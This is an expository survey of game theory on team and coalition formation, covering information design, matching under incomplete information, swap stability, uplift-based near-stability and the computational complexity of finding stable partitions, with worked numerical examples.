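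The proof for concave payoffs is only a sketch. It relies on the argument for pairs, so it has the same gap when there are several clusters. The method also needs a small change. Reversing both abilities in a pair with one able member still leaves one able member, but reversing all three in a team with two able members would leave only one. The organiser can instead rotate which member is unable, so that each is able with probability 2/3.

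In one example, each member of a three-person team receives 0, 3, 5 or 6 when the team has zero, one, two or three able members. Suppose a team is known to have exactly two able members, and an outsider, able with an independent probability of 2/3, could take someone's place. The new team would have one, two or three able members with probabilities 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. The expected payoff would fall from 5 to 4.78, so the team rejects the replacement.

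For people who know their own ability, the theorem has an extra condition, which Hssaine and Banerjee call discrete regularity. For concave payoffs it is

k₁u(k₁) − (k₁ − 1)u(k₁ − 1) > (k₂ + 1)u(k₂ + 1) − k₂u(k₂), for all k₁ > k₂ ≥ 1.

Suppose a team with k₁ able members swaps one of them for an unable member of a team with k₂ able members. The left side of the condition is the fall in the combined payoff of the able people in the stronger team, and the right side is the rise in the weaker team. The condition therefore means that able people as a group lose from mixing. It makes sense only for teams that differ by at least two able members, because the two sides are equal when k₁ = k₂ + 1 and the strict inequality can't hold. For convex payoffs, a matching condition ensures that unable people as a group lose when teams become less mixed.

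Payoffs of 0, 10, 14 and 15 violate the condition. If all three members of one team are able and another team has one able member, the four able people get a total of 3 × 15 + 10 = 55. With two on each team, they would get 4 × 14 = 56, so they would welcome the change. Payoffs of 0, 10, 14 and 17 satisfy the condition, because the same change would reduce their total from 61 to 56.

Even then, the theorem doesn't follow. Hssaine and Banerjee prove that any single exchange that raises the total hurts able people. A combination of exchanges can raise the total and help everyone. Suppose the organiser finds six random teams, one without an able member and five with two each, and rearranges these 18 people:

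| | Able members in each team | Average payoff of the 10 able people | Average payoff of the 8 unable people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 8.75 | 210 |
| After | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 14.2 | 10 | 222 |

One exchange between a team with no able members and a team with two leaves each with one, which raises the total a lot but hurts able people. Two more exchanges each turn a pair of teams with two able members apiece into a team with one and a team with three. These lower the total a little but make up for the able people's loss.

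Suppose the organiser does this for a small share of the random teams in a large cluster and announces only the final teams. Both able and unable people then expect higher payoffs than with no announcement. The teams are also group stable, because no one wants to join another team. Any two members of a team are now slightly more likely to be both able or both unable, which makes them less valuable on average to a newcomer when payoffs are concave. So when people know their own ability, no improvement is possible for pairs, but one is possible for larger teams.

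### What an offer to leave reveals

People who know their own ability may reveal it by what they are willing to do. Suppose six people know whether they are able, and the organiser recommends mixed pairs using the rule that announces only the pairs. An able person expects 2.56 from their partner and 2.69 from anyone else, so they want to leave. An unable person expects 1.76 from their partner and 1.23 from anyone else, so they want to stay. An offer to leave is evidence of being able, so anyone who understands this will accept it. The recommended pairs would break up even if participation weren't a problem.

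People who start out ignorant can also learn from working together, so the organiser's arrangement lasts only until they find out what their partners can do. Suppose C and E know that one of them is able, and E turns out not to be. C then learns that C is able, which in the six-person example means that D is able too. C and D would both gain by pairing up, since each would get 3 instead of 2.

In *Stable Matching With Incomplete Information*, Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2014) study markets where firms don't know the ability of workers at other firms. A firm considering such a worker should draw inferences from the worker's willingness to come and from the fact that nobody else has already upset the current arrangement. A matching is unstable only if some worker and firm would both gain by pairing up, whatever the firm could reasonably believe about the worker's ability.

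The working paper *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information* (2013) has an example with three workers whose abilities are 1, 2 and 3, but the firms don't know which worker has which ability. The firm and worker in a match each get the worker's ability times the firm's quality, and either can also pay the other.

| Worker's ability | Firm's quality | Payment to the worker | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
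|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 6 | 14 |

The worker of ability 2 and the firm of quality 4 could both gain by matching if the worker paid the firm a little less than 2. But the firm knows only that its own worker has ability 3, so the applicant could have ability 1, in which case the firm would lose. The firm can't rule this out from the applicant's willingness to match, because a worker of ability 1 would also want the job.

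The firm can still work out the applicant's ability. If the applicant had ability 1, the firm of quality 5 would know that it employed the weakest worker. It would gain by hiring the worker at the firm of quality 2, who would have to be better and would accept. Since this hasn't happened, the applicant must have ability 2. The firm considering the applicant should therefore hire them, so the matching is unstable.

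Liu and colleagues prove that stable outcomes always exist and include all those that would be stable if everyone's ability were known. If payments are allowed and ability is worth more at better firms, every stable outcome also has the highest total payoff. Without the assumption about ability, uncertainty can keep an inefficient match stable. In another of their examples, a firm would gain by hiring a worker of ability 3 but lose by hiring one of ability 1. Both would accept the same wages, so the firm can't tell them apart and doesn't hire.

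Teams that share a mark have no wages to adjust. *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers* (2026) explains that a wage is both a price and a filter, because the set of workers willing to move changes with it, whereas without payments there is only one such set. *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* (2025) notes that the set of stable outcomes under Liu and colleagues' definition is much larger without payments than with them.

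*Matching with Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2023) shows that an offer can be informative even without payments. In its example, two people each have a good or a bad type, with equal probability. Suppose the first person gets 1 from a partnership if their own type is good and −2 if it is bad. The second gets 1 if both types are good and −2 otherwise. If the second person ignored what the offer reveals, they would expect at best 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 and refuse. But only a first person with a good type would make the offer, so a second person with a good type should accept.

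Now suppose that both people get 1 if both types are good and −2 otherwise. Each expects −0.5 even if their own type is good, so neither makes an offer that the other could learn from. They stay apart even when both are good. Liu argues that this outcome is implausible because a bad person would lose from the partnership, so a good person who claimed to be good would be believed. He therefore proposes a stricter condition on beliefs that rules it out.

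It is harder for able people to convince others that they are able in Hssaine and Banerjee's model, because unable people also gain from an able partner and so have good reason to claim to be able. People may prefer to test each other. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) lets two people test each other before they leave their partners. It finds that as tests become free and perfect, stable outcomes approach those that would be stable if abilities were known, and that testing never lowers total welfare in its model. In a team problem with concave payoffs, though, free and perfect tests would lead able people to team up with each other, which gives the lowest total payoff.

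There seems to be no comparable theory for replacements in larger teams. Liu and colleagues consider only deviations by pairs, partly because members of larger groups could pool what they know, and a theory would have to explain why they would do so truthfully. The same problem arises when two students want to replace a third, since each may have noticed different things about the newcomer.

### Announcing more than the teams

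Vosooghi (2017), in *Information Design In Coalition Formation Games*, studied a related problem before Hssaine and Banerjee did. A sender researches something that affects everyone's payoffs, such as the damage from pollution, and chooses what to tell potential members of a coalition, such as an environmental agreement. The information affects how many join the coalition, whereas in team formation it affects who works with whom.

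*Persuading Stable Matching* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) is the closest later work. It studies matching between two sides, such as passengers and drivers, where the organiser knows the state of the world, such as the traffic, and has preferences over the pairs. People's values for each other can depend on the state in any way, so they need not rank partners by expected ability. The model has no participation constraint.

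In their main example, announcing only the pairs isn't enough. There are two people on each side, a₁ and a₂, and b₁ and b₂, and two equally likely states. The organiser wants to match a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂. The only pair that might block this is a₁ and b₂, with these values:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁'s value for b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁'s value for b₂ | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
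| b₂'s value for a₂ | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| b₂'s value for a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In state 1, a₁ doesn't want b₂, and in state 2, b₂ doesn't want a₁, so the organiser's matching is stable in both states if people know which one they are in. If the organiser announces only this matching in both states, people learn nothing about the state. On average, a₁ and b₂ then prefer each other to their assigned partners, so the matching is unstable. Shaki and colleagues prove that it is always enough to announce a matching together with everyone's order of preference over partners.

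There is no general rule for how much an organiser should reveal. When people have identical prior abilities and payoffs are concave, announcing only the pairs keeps able people from finding each other. In this example, however, replacing a member is tempting only on average, and more information removes that temptation.

Shaki and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best rule efficiently if people fall into a small number of types. If there are instead few possible states and no coincidental ties, it can efficiently find the best public announcement, but finding the best private messages is computationally hard.

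Private messages might still make stability easier to achieve. Liu describes a 2010 paper by Archishman Chakraborty, Alessandro Citanna and Michael Ostrovsky on matching students with schools when students don't know their own quality and each school has its own information about them. In that setting, mechanisms that leave nobody wanting to rematch always exist if each participant sees only their own match, but may not exist if everyone sees the whole matching. Similarly, students can infer less about everyone else if an instructor tells them only who their own partner is.

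## Equal-sized teams: swaps and near-stability

The organisers in the previous section let people choose their teammates but not the size of their teams. When team sizes are fixed, a player can join another team only if somebody else moves the other way. Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli, in *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions* (2022), compare this to a conference dinner with exactly one seat for each guest. Guests who dislike their table can't squeeze in at another, and friends can't set up a new one, so guests can only exchange seats.

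### Whose gain counts

The smallest such exchange is a swap, in which two players from different teams trade places. A partition is strictly swap stable if no swap would benefit both players. Bilò and colleagues also define two more demanding conditions. Swap stability requires that no swap would benefit one player without hurting the other. The other condition requires that no swap would raise the two players' total payoff, because the player who gained could then compensate the one who lost.

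None of these conditions gives the players' teammates a say. An alternative is to let the receiving teams refuse, as under individual stability. Each player's old teammates receive the other player, so this rule gives everyone in both teams a veto. Every allowed swap then benefits the two players who trade places and hurts nobody. Such swaps can't go on forever, so whatever the preferences, there is a partition where no such swap remains.

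For 100 people in teams of five, the table compares both kinds of swap to replacement, the move that defines group stability, and to blocking by any five people.

| Change | Who has to gain | Who has no say | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap that both players want | The two players | Their teammates | 4,750 |
| Swap that the receiving teams accept | The two players, and nobody else on either team may lose | Nobody on either team | 4,750 |
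| Replacement | The newcomer and the four remaining members | The displaced member and the newcomer's old teammates | 9,500 |
| Any new team of five | All five members | Everyone they leave behind | 75,287,520 |

With n people in teams of a, each person can trade places with the n − a people on other teams, which gives n(n − a)/2 swaps. Each swap involves two replacements, one in each team, so there are at most n(n − a) replacements. To check whether a partition is in the core restricted to size a, we may have to look at every set of a people.

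A computer checking a million changes per second would need about a hundredth of a second for the replacements and 75 seconds for the sets of five. With teams of ten, there are 9,000 replacements but about 17 trillion sets, and checking the sets would take 200 days. Each replacement is also easy to check when preferences are additively separable, because a remaining member gains exactly when they value the newcomer more than the person who leaves.

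### Partitions that pass one test and fail the other

Neither group stability nor strict swap stability implies the other. Suppose teammates share a mark equal to the sum of their abilities. When two players trade places, the total of the two teams' marks stays the same, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Every partition is therefore swap stable under all three of Bilò and colleagues' conditions, but if everyone's ability is different, only the sorted partition is group stable. Swaps can't break up an unsorted partition because the weaker player would have to agree to leave the stronger team, whereas the definition of group stability lets a team replace a member without that member's agreement.

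In the other direction, Bilò and colleagues give an example with four players in two pairs. The players value each other as follows:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's values | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2's values | 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Player 3's values | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Player 4's values | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |

If the pairs are {1,2} and {3,4}, players 1 and 4 each go from 2 to 3 by trading places. This gives {1,3} and {2,4}, where players 2 and 3 each go from 2 to 3 by trading places, which restores the original pairs. In the only other pairing, {1,4} and {2,3}, everybody gets 1, and any two players from different pairs would gain by trading places. So no pairing is strictly swap stable. But {1,2}, {3,4} is group stable, because players 1 and 4 would need players 3 and 2 as their new partners, and those two would refuse since each would drop from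 3 to 2. The pairing {1,3}, {2,4} is group stable for the same reason.

The four-roommates game, by contrast, has no group stable pairing, but it has a strictly swap stable one whatever student 4's ranking. If students 1 and 2 share a room, the only swap that could benefit both players is between 2 and 4, and student 4 gains from it only if they prefer student 1 to student 3. Similarly, pairing 2 with 3 fails only if student 4 prefers 2 to 1, and pairing 1 with 3 fails only if student 4 prefers 3 to 2. Student 4 can't have all three preferences at once, so at least one pairing is strictly swap stable.

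### When swaps have to stop

Bilò and colleagues prove that if preferences are additively separable and any two players value each other equally, a swap stable partition exists under any of their three conditions. The argument resembles the one for single moves in symmetric games. A swap changes the total payoff of all players by exactly twice the combined gain of the two who trade places. Every swap that breaks one of the conditions therefore raises the total, so such swaps must eventually stop.

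The partition with the highest total is therefore swap stable, so the price of stability, which is the highest possible total divided by the total in the best stable partition, is 1. The price of anarchy uses the worst stable partition instead and can be much higher.

Suppose Ana is friends with Ben and Chloe, who aren't friends with each other, and everyone's payoff is the number of friends they share a room with. Ben and Chloe share a double room and Ana has a single. Ana would gain by trading places with Chloe, but Chloe wouldn't, because she would have no friend with her in either room. The arrangement is strictly swap stable with a total payoff of 0, although Ana and Ben would get 1 each in the double room, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. The arrangement is no longer stable if replacements are allowed, because Ana and Ben would both gain if Ana took Chloe's place.

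Counting swaps that benefit one player and don't hurt the other also solves the problem. Under that condition, if everybody has at least one friend, the highest total is at most 2k − 1 times the total in any stable partition, where k is the number of teams. With four teams, a stable partition could have as little as a seventh of the highest total. Bilò and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general, but their worst cases have one large team and k − 1 teams of one person, so the bound may be too pessimistic for teams of equal size.

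Some organisers allow a range of sizes. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) study partitions into exactly k groups, each with its own minimum and maximum size. They require only that nobody would strictly prefer to be alone, which is a much weaker condition than any of those above.

### Runners of similar pace

de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, compare swaps with single moves, which they call jumps. In their example, marathon runners want to train with others of similar pace, and the number of groups is limited because there are only so many coaches. Each runner has a number, such as their pace, and a cost that depends on how much it differs from the numbers of the others in the group. The cost can be the average difference, the largest difference, or the share of groupmates who differ by more than some threshold. A partition is jump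 stable if nobody can lower their cost by moving to another group, which is the notion that Milchtaich and Winter used for the average difference.

Stable partitions always exist under both notions and all three costs, but the players don't always reach a jump stable one. In one example, twelve people with the numbers 1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 14 are split into two groups. Four of them, at 5, 1, 9 and 7, change groups one after another, then change back in the same order. Each of these eight moves lowers the mover's average difference.

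Swaps can't form such a loop. A jump changes the sizes of two groups, so their averages have new denominators and the total cost can rise even though the player who jumps gains. A swap keeps every group the same size, so each average is a sum divided by a constant. The potential argument for symmetric values then works again, and each swap that benefits both players lowers the total cost. De la Haye and colleagues show that swaps must also stop under the other two costs. Jumps are guaranteed to stop only when the cost is the largest difference.

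Fixing the sizes also affects whether the best partition is stable. Suppose seven runners form the groups {1,1,1} and {4,6,8,8}, which gives the lowest total of average differences for two groups. The runner at 4 has an average difference of 3.33 and would have 3 in the other group, so this runner jumps, and the total rises from 9.33 to 10. If the groups have to keep their sizes, the runner at 4 can move only by swapping with a runner at 1, and none of them wants to swap. In general, the price of stability is 1 for swaps, but it can exceed 1 for jumps.

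The worst stable partition can be very bad under either notion. Suppose four runners are at 0, two at 6 and two at 10, and they form groups of two, two and four as {0,0}, {0,0} and {6,6,10,10}. Nobody at 0 has a reason to move, and nobody at 6 or 10 wants to join them. Each runner in the group of four differs from their teammates by 2.67 on average. With the groups {0,0,0,0}, {6,6} and {10,10}, everyone's average difference would be 0, but reaching that partition would require several runners to move at once.

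Every partition that sorts the runners by pace is swap stable, whatever the group sizes, but the one with the lowest total cost may not be sorted. For example, with paces 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and groups of four and five, the groups {1,1,3,3} and {2,2,2,2,2} have a total cost of 5.33, while the sorted groups {1,1,2,2} and {2,2,2,3,3} have a total cost of 5.67. Putting the slowest and fastest runners together leaves the other five with partners of exactly their own pace.

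### Three to a room

Beyond swap stability, we can require that no set of *a* people would all gain by forming a team. For teams of three, this is a three-person version of the roommates problem. According to McKay and Manlove's *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences* (2021), Ng and Hirschberg first formulated this version in 1991, with each person ranking every possible pair of partners, and showed that a stable partition may not exist.

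Later researchers studied more structured preferences, but stable teams still did not always exist. Huang required each person's ranking of pairs to be consistent with some ranking of individuals. Arkin and colleagues placed people in a space and derived their preferences from their positions.

McKay and Manlove find that, under additively separable preferences, a stable partition may not exist even if each person values every other person at 0 or 1. If any two people also value each other equally, a stable partition always exists.

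Mutual friendship limits who would want to leave. Suppose we form teams of three mutual friends until no such trio is left among the remaining people, then put everyone else in trios at random. Members of the first teams have the highest possible payoff, 2, so they will never leave. If Ana, Ben and Chloe would all gain by forming a new team, each must have a friend in it. They can't all be friends with each other, so one of them, say Ben, is friends with both of the others.

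- Ana and Chloe would each get 1. They must have had 0 before, so they leave no friends behind.
- Ben would get 2. He must have had at most 1 before, so he leaves at most one friend behind.

The total payoff doesn't have to rise, though, because the people left behind must form new trios. If Ana, Ben and Chloe come from three different teams, three pairs remain, and one pair has to split up. Suppose each pair are friends and Ben also leaves a friend behind. Ana, Ben and Chloe then gain 3 in total, Ben's old friend loses 1, and the pair that splits up loses 2, so the total stays the same. The argument that swaps must stop therefore doesn't carry over. McKay and Manlove give an algorithm that finds a stable partition in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of people. Any such partition is also group stable.

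When the values are less restricted, a group stable partition into trios may not exist. *Envy-freeness in 3D Hedonic Games* (2022) describes group stability as the absence of "j-envy". A player has j-envy for a member of another trio if the player and that trio's other two members would all gain from the player taking that member's place. From any network, we can construct a game that has a group stable partition only if the network's points can be divided into triangles. Many networks can't be divided this way, so their games have no group stable partition.

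Problems about trios are typically hard to solve, so *Algorithmic aspects of fixed-size coalition formation* (McKay, 2022) covers approximate solutions and restricted cases.

### How much a breakaway team could gain

If no partition is stable, an organiser may settle for one that people have little reason to leave. Atef Yekta, Bergman and Day (2018), in *On Finding Stable and Efficient Solutions for the Team Formation Problem*, propose a way to measure this. Each person gives every other person a score, and a person's payoff is the sum of their scores for their teammates. If a set of people could form a team of the required size without lowering anyone's payoff within the set, the set's uplift is the sum of its members' gains. The partition's maximum uplift is the highest uplift of any such set.

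If a partition has a maximum uplift of 0, no new team of the required size would benefit any of its members without hurting another. The partition is then in the strict core restricted to teams of that size, so it is also group stable.

The four-roommates game has no stable pairing, but some pairings come closer than others. Suppose the scores are:

- Student 1 gives 10 to student 2, 5 to student 3 and 0 to student 4.
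- Student 2 gives 10 to student 3, 9 to student 1 and 0 to student 4.
- Student 3 gives 10 to student 1, 5 to student 2 and 4 to student 4.
- Student 4 gives everybody 0.

| Rooms | Total payoff | Pair that would leave | Maximum uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 23 | {2,3} | 2 |
| {2,3}, {1,4} | 15 | {1,3} | 10 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 15 | {1,2} | 14 |

An almost stable pairing can also be defined as one with the fewest blocking pairs. Each pairing here has one, so counting them doesn't help us choose. Uplift helps us choose because students 2 and 3 would each gain only 1 by leaving the pairing in the top row, and even a small inconvenience in moving would keep them where they are.

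The measure has drawbacks. Adding up gains makes sense only if a point is worth about as much to one person as to another, so Atef Yekta and colleagues rescale everyone's scores to make them comparable. Also, a set whose members would gain 20 in total doesn't count if one of them would lose 1, even though the others might easily persuade that person to join.

### Finding a partition with little uplift

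The organiser's problem has two levels. At the upper level, the organiser chooses a partition to maximise

α × total payoff − (1 − α) × maximum uplift,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the total payoff. At the lower level, the maximum uplift is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, which looks for the new team with the most to gain from leaving the chosen partition.

There are about 4.5 trillion ways to divide 24 people into six teams of four, and 10,626 possible teams to check for each. To avoid listing every team in advance, the best algorithm in the study starts with about a hundred and solves the problem as if no others existed, allowing fractions of teams. It then looks for another team that would improve the solution, or a breakaway team with a higher uplift than the solution assumes. It adds what it finds and solves the problem again. When it finds nothing more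 to add, the result is a limit on how good any partition can be. The algorithm then splits the problem into cases, according to whether a particular team forms, until it has a partition made of whole teams that reaches the limit.

Atef Yekta and colleagues tested this on 220 simulated groups of 8 to 32 people, in teams of 2 to 12, with five values of α for each group. In some groups, people largely agreed on who was a good teammate, and in others their scores were independent or depended on similarity. With a limit of 30 minutes per run, the algorithm found the exact solution to 566 of the 1,100 problems, according to the main results table (the text elsewhere gives 637). A method that lists every possible team at the start solved 363.

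Giving up a little total payoff can make teams much more stable. In five groups of eight people who had to form two teams of four and largely agreed on who was good, the highest total payoff averaged 319. At that total, the maximum uplift was 36.6, or about 9 for each member of the breakaway team, compared with an average payoff of about 40 per person. When total payoff and stability were weighted equally, the total fell by only 5%, to 304.2, and the maximum uplift fell to 0.

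A partition can sometimes be made more stable without lowering the total payoff. In 197 groups, the algorithm found the best partition both with α = 1, when only the total payoff counts, and with α = 0.99. The two partitions always had the same total payoff, but in 26 groups the one for α = 0.99 had a lower maximum uplift, by 35% on average. In three of those 26, it was completely stable.

A small weight on the total payoff also helps an organiser who cares only about stability. Within the time limit, α = 0.01 led to a lower maximum uplift than α = 0 in 131 of the 220 groups and a higher one in only 3, although in theory α = 0 gives the lowest possible uplift. In 59 groups, α = 0.01 led to a completely stable partition when α = 0 had not. People with good teammates have less to gain by leaving, so the total payoff helps guide the search.

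Atef Yekta and colleagues also compare their results with two simpler procedures. In the Harvard Business School Draft, randomly chosen captains take turns picking teammates, and the order reverses each round. In One-Player-One-Pick, people who aren't captains choose a team in random order, and each may then pick one more member. People in teams formed by these procedures could gain up to 30% on average by joining a breakaway team, compared with less than 4% when the algorithm used α = 0.01.

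When people largely agree on who is good, however, the draft gives more equal teams than reducing uplift does. Reducing uplift puts some of the most popular people together, since they would otherwise leave to join each other. For the same reason, the sorted partition was the only group stable one when everyone agreed about ability.

Rules about the mix of people on each team, such as a minimum number with some skill, can also make teams less stable. Adding such rules hardly changed the average total payoff, but for some group and team sizes it more than doubled the maximum uplift, even though breakaway teams had to follow the same rules.

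## Many players: how hard stable partitions are to find, and how often they exist

The algorithm of Atef Yekta and colleagues often ran out of time, although no problem had more than 32 people. A better algorithm might finish more of them, but for most kinds of stability, no algorithm can be fast on every game unless P = NP. The proofs use games built to be difficult, and games drawn at random can behave quite differently.

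### Describing what players want

With n players, each has 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions to rank, so every additional player doubles everyone's list. A list has 512 coalitions with 10 players and about 537 million with 30.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, so whether a problem is hard depends on how we describe the game. If the input spells out every ranking, checking whether a partition is in the core is fast, but only because the input is already as long as the search. In his survey *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, Gerhard Woeginger calls this description wasteful and lists as an open problem exactly how hard it is, with this description, to decide whether a core partition exists.

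Ballester suggested that players list only the coalitions they like at least as much as being alone, since a core partition can't put a player in any other. These lists are short if players are choosy. In an additively separable game, each player states one value for every other player, so 30 players need only 30 × 29 = 870 numbers.

### Planting three-player cycles

A yes-or-no question is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof of every "yes". An NP-complete question is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Ballester proved that, when players list the coalitions they accept, deciding whether a core partition exists is NP-complete. The same is true of Nash stable partitions and of individually stable partitions.

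Woeginger's survey has a short proof for the core. It starts from an NP-complete puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets: given some elements and a list of triples, can you choose triples that contain every element exactly once? To turn the puzzle into a game, create three players x, x′ and x″ for each element x, with these preferences:

- x: any listed triple that contains x ≻ {x,x″} ≻ {x,x′} ≻ {x}
- x′: {x,x′} ≻ {x′,x″} ≻ {x′}
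- x″: {x′,x″} ≻ {x,x″} ≻ {x″}

Without the triples, this is the three-player game with a cycle of favourite partners. If x isn't in a triple, then x, x′ and x″ have no stable arrangement among themselves. If x is in a triple, it is in a favourite coalition and won't leave, so x′ and x″ settle for each other. A core partition therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Suppose the elements are 1 to 6 and the triples are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The game has 18 players, and its core partition consists of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and six pairs. If we replace {4,5,6} with {1,5,6}, any two triples overlap, so at most one can form. At least three elements are then left over, and each has its own unending cycle.

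The same game also works for Nash and individual stability. When the puzzle has a solution, the only player who might want to move is x′, who would like to be in a pair with x. But x is already in a triple, so joining x would make a group of four, and x′ would rather be alone. When the puzzle has no solution, some cycle of three remains, and that cycle has no individually stable partition.

### When even checking is hard

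With Ballester's lists, a computer can easily check whether a partition is in the core by testing whether any listed coalition blocks it. Additive games come without such lists. The input for thirty players is only 870 numbers, but those players can form about a billion coalitions. Woeginger reports that deciding whether some coalition blocks a given partition is NP-complete in these games, a result he credits to Sung and Dimitrov.

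Finding a core partition then involves one search inside another, because we need a partition that no possible coalition blocks. Questions of the form "is there an X such that every Y passes a quick test?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level, NP, contains questions that require only the search for X. Woeginger proved that deciding whether an additive game has a core partition is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any question in Σ₂ᵖ. Atef Yekta and colleagues faced the same two-level structure.

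*Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) extends the result to the strict core, and to games in which values are symmetric and most of them are zero. According to *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024), core existence stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if each player cares about only a limited number of others and no value exceeds a fixed limit. Deciding whether a Nash stable or individually stable partition exists is only NP-complete in additive games, because a proposed partition can be checked quickly. With 30 players, there are fewer than 900 single moves to check.

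Knowing that a stable partition exists doesn't always make it easier to find one. Every symmetric additive game has a Nash stable partition, but Bullinger and Kraiczy cite a proof that finding one is as hard as any problem of reaching a local optimum by repeated improvements, and nobody knows a fast general method for those. Preferences based on friends and enemies show how much the details matter:

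- If players first want as few enemies as possible, and then as many friends as possible, a core partition always exists but is NP-hard to find.
- If they first want as many friends as possible, and then as few enemies as possible, finding one is easy. We group people who can reach each other in both directions through chains of friendship.

For example, suppose Ana considers Ben a friend, Ben considers Chloe a friend, Chloe considers Ana a friend, and Dev also considers Ana a friend. In the friends-first version, the partition into {Ana, Ben, Chloe} and {Dev} is in the core. Dev would like to join the trio, but none of them considers him a friend.

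### Single moves that may never settle

An organiser could let people move one at a time until nobody wants to, instead of computing a partition. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, show that, from a given starting partition, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition, and also NP-hard to decide whether some sequence goes on forever. Both results hold for additive games and for games in which players care about the average value of their groupmates.

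Their results cover many consent rules, under which a move needs the support of some percentage of the old group and some percentage of the new one, not counting members who are indifferent. Nash stability sets both percentages to 0, individual stability sets them to 0 and 100, and contractual individual stability sets both to 100. Zech and Bullinger prove that the prediction is hard for every combination except 100 and 100. It is hard even when a move needs 99% support in the old group and 100% in the new one.

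The proof again embeds small unstable games in a large one, but now the players' moves act out attempts to solve the exact-cover puzzle. Players representing elements gather in groups, and a player representing a triple can join a group only when the elements there are exactly the three in its triple. If enough triple players join groups, a chain of moves follows that frees one special player. In one version, the freed player can join an unstable game and stop its cycle. In the other, the freed player starts a cycle that would not otherwise occur.

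If everyone affected must consent to each move, the moves always come to an end, but Zech and Bullinger construct additive games in which players who start alone can make exponentially many moves first. A shortcut always exists, since each final group has exactly one member who never moved, and the others can join that member directly. If 30 people end up in ten groups, 20 moves are enough. But we find this shortcut by looking back at the long route. Zech and Bullinger also give a method that is fast when few players like somebody who is indifferent to them. With s such players among n, it needs at most sˢ + n moves, which is 127 for three such players among 100.

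When players start alone, nobody ends up worse off than alone, whereas the leader algorithm of Aziz and colleagues left two players at the round table worse off. Bullinger and colleagues also found and corrected a mistake in that algorithm. When a player chooses between joining an existing group and starting a new one, the algorithm ignores friends who could join the existing group too. Suppose Ana and Ben have each started a group and like nobody. Chloe values Ana at 6, Dev at 5 and Ben at 2, and Dev values Ben at 1. Ana dislikes Dev, Ben dislikes Ana, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Chloe joins Ana, because 6 is more than she would get with Dev alone. Dev then joins Ben. Now Chloe would get 7 by joining Ben and Dev, and nobody would object, so the partition isn't contractually individually stable. In the corrected version, Chloe counts Dev when she considers Ben's group, so she joins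 Ben and brings Dev with her.

Bullinger and colleagues also show that even if groups can have at most μ members, deciding whether an additive game has a Nash stable or individually stable partition is NP-complete for every μ of two or more.

### Games drawn at random

Bullinger and Kraiczy study typical games rather than the worst ones. They assume additively separable preferences and draw every player's value for every other player independently from the same probability distribution. They work out how the probability that a stable partition exists changes as the number of players n grows.

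| Kind of stability | Distribution of values | Probability that a stable partition exists, as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual Nash | Any | Tends to 1 |
| Nash | Uniform, with a positive average | Tends to 1 |
| Nash | Uniform between −1 and 1 | Tends to 0 |
| Individual | Uniform between −1 and 1 | Tends to 1 |

The top two rows of the table have simple proofs, because putting everyone in one group usually works. Under contractual Nash stability, a player can't leave if even one member of the old group would be worse off. If any value is positive with probability ε, the chance that everybody has at least one person who wants them to stay is

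(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.7% for ten players and 99.7% for 100. If values are never positive, everyone can stay alone. When the average value is positive, each player's total in one big group is almost certain to be positive too, so nobody wants to leave. Neither leaving everyone alone nor forming one big group would be much use to a teacher who needs project groups.

When players' values lie between −1 and 1, Nash stability fails, as a counting argument shows. In a partition into k groups, each player must like their own group at least as much as every other group, and the chance that all n players do is at most (1/k)ⁿ. There are at most kⁿ/k! such partitions, so the chance that any of them is Nash stable is at most 1/k!, which is tiny when there are many groups. When there are few groups, many players will dislike all of them and prefer to be alone. For 1,000 players in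 four groups of at least two, the chance that nobody prefers to be alone is about (15/16)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁸.

Individual stability is easier to satisfy because groups can refuse newcomers. Bullinger and Kraiczy's algorithm forms small cliques whose members all value each other at 0.5 or more. It merges 20 cliques at a time, as long as nobody dislikes the others too much, and then adds each leftover player to a different group. The size of the groups is proportional to log n. Each member of a group objects to a given outsider with probability one half, so the chance that nobody objects is at most n^(−19/8). There are at most n² combinations of an outsider and a group, so the chance that at least one outsider can join a group is at most n^(−3/8).

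This result holds in the limit and gives little information about groups of a realistic size. The proof bounds the chance that a merge fails by 38t × e^(−t/12800), where t is the size of a clique. This bound drops below 1 only when t exceeds about 200,000. Since t is about half of log₁₆ n, the number of players n would need nearly half a million digits. Individually stable partitions may also be common in random games with 30 players, but the theorem doesn't show that.

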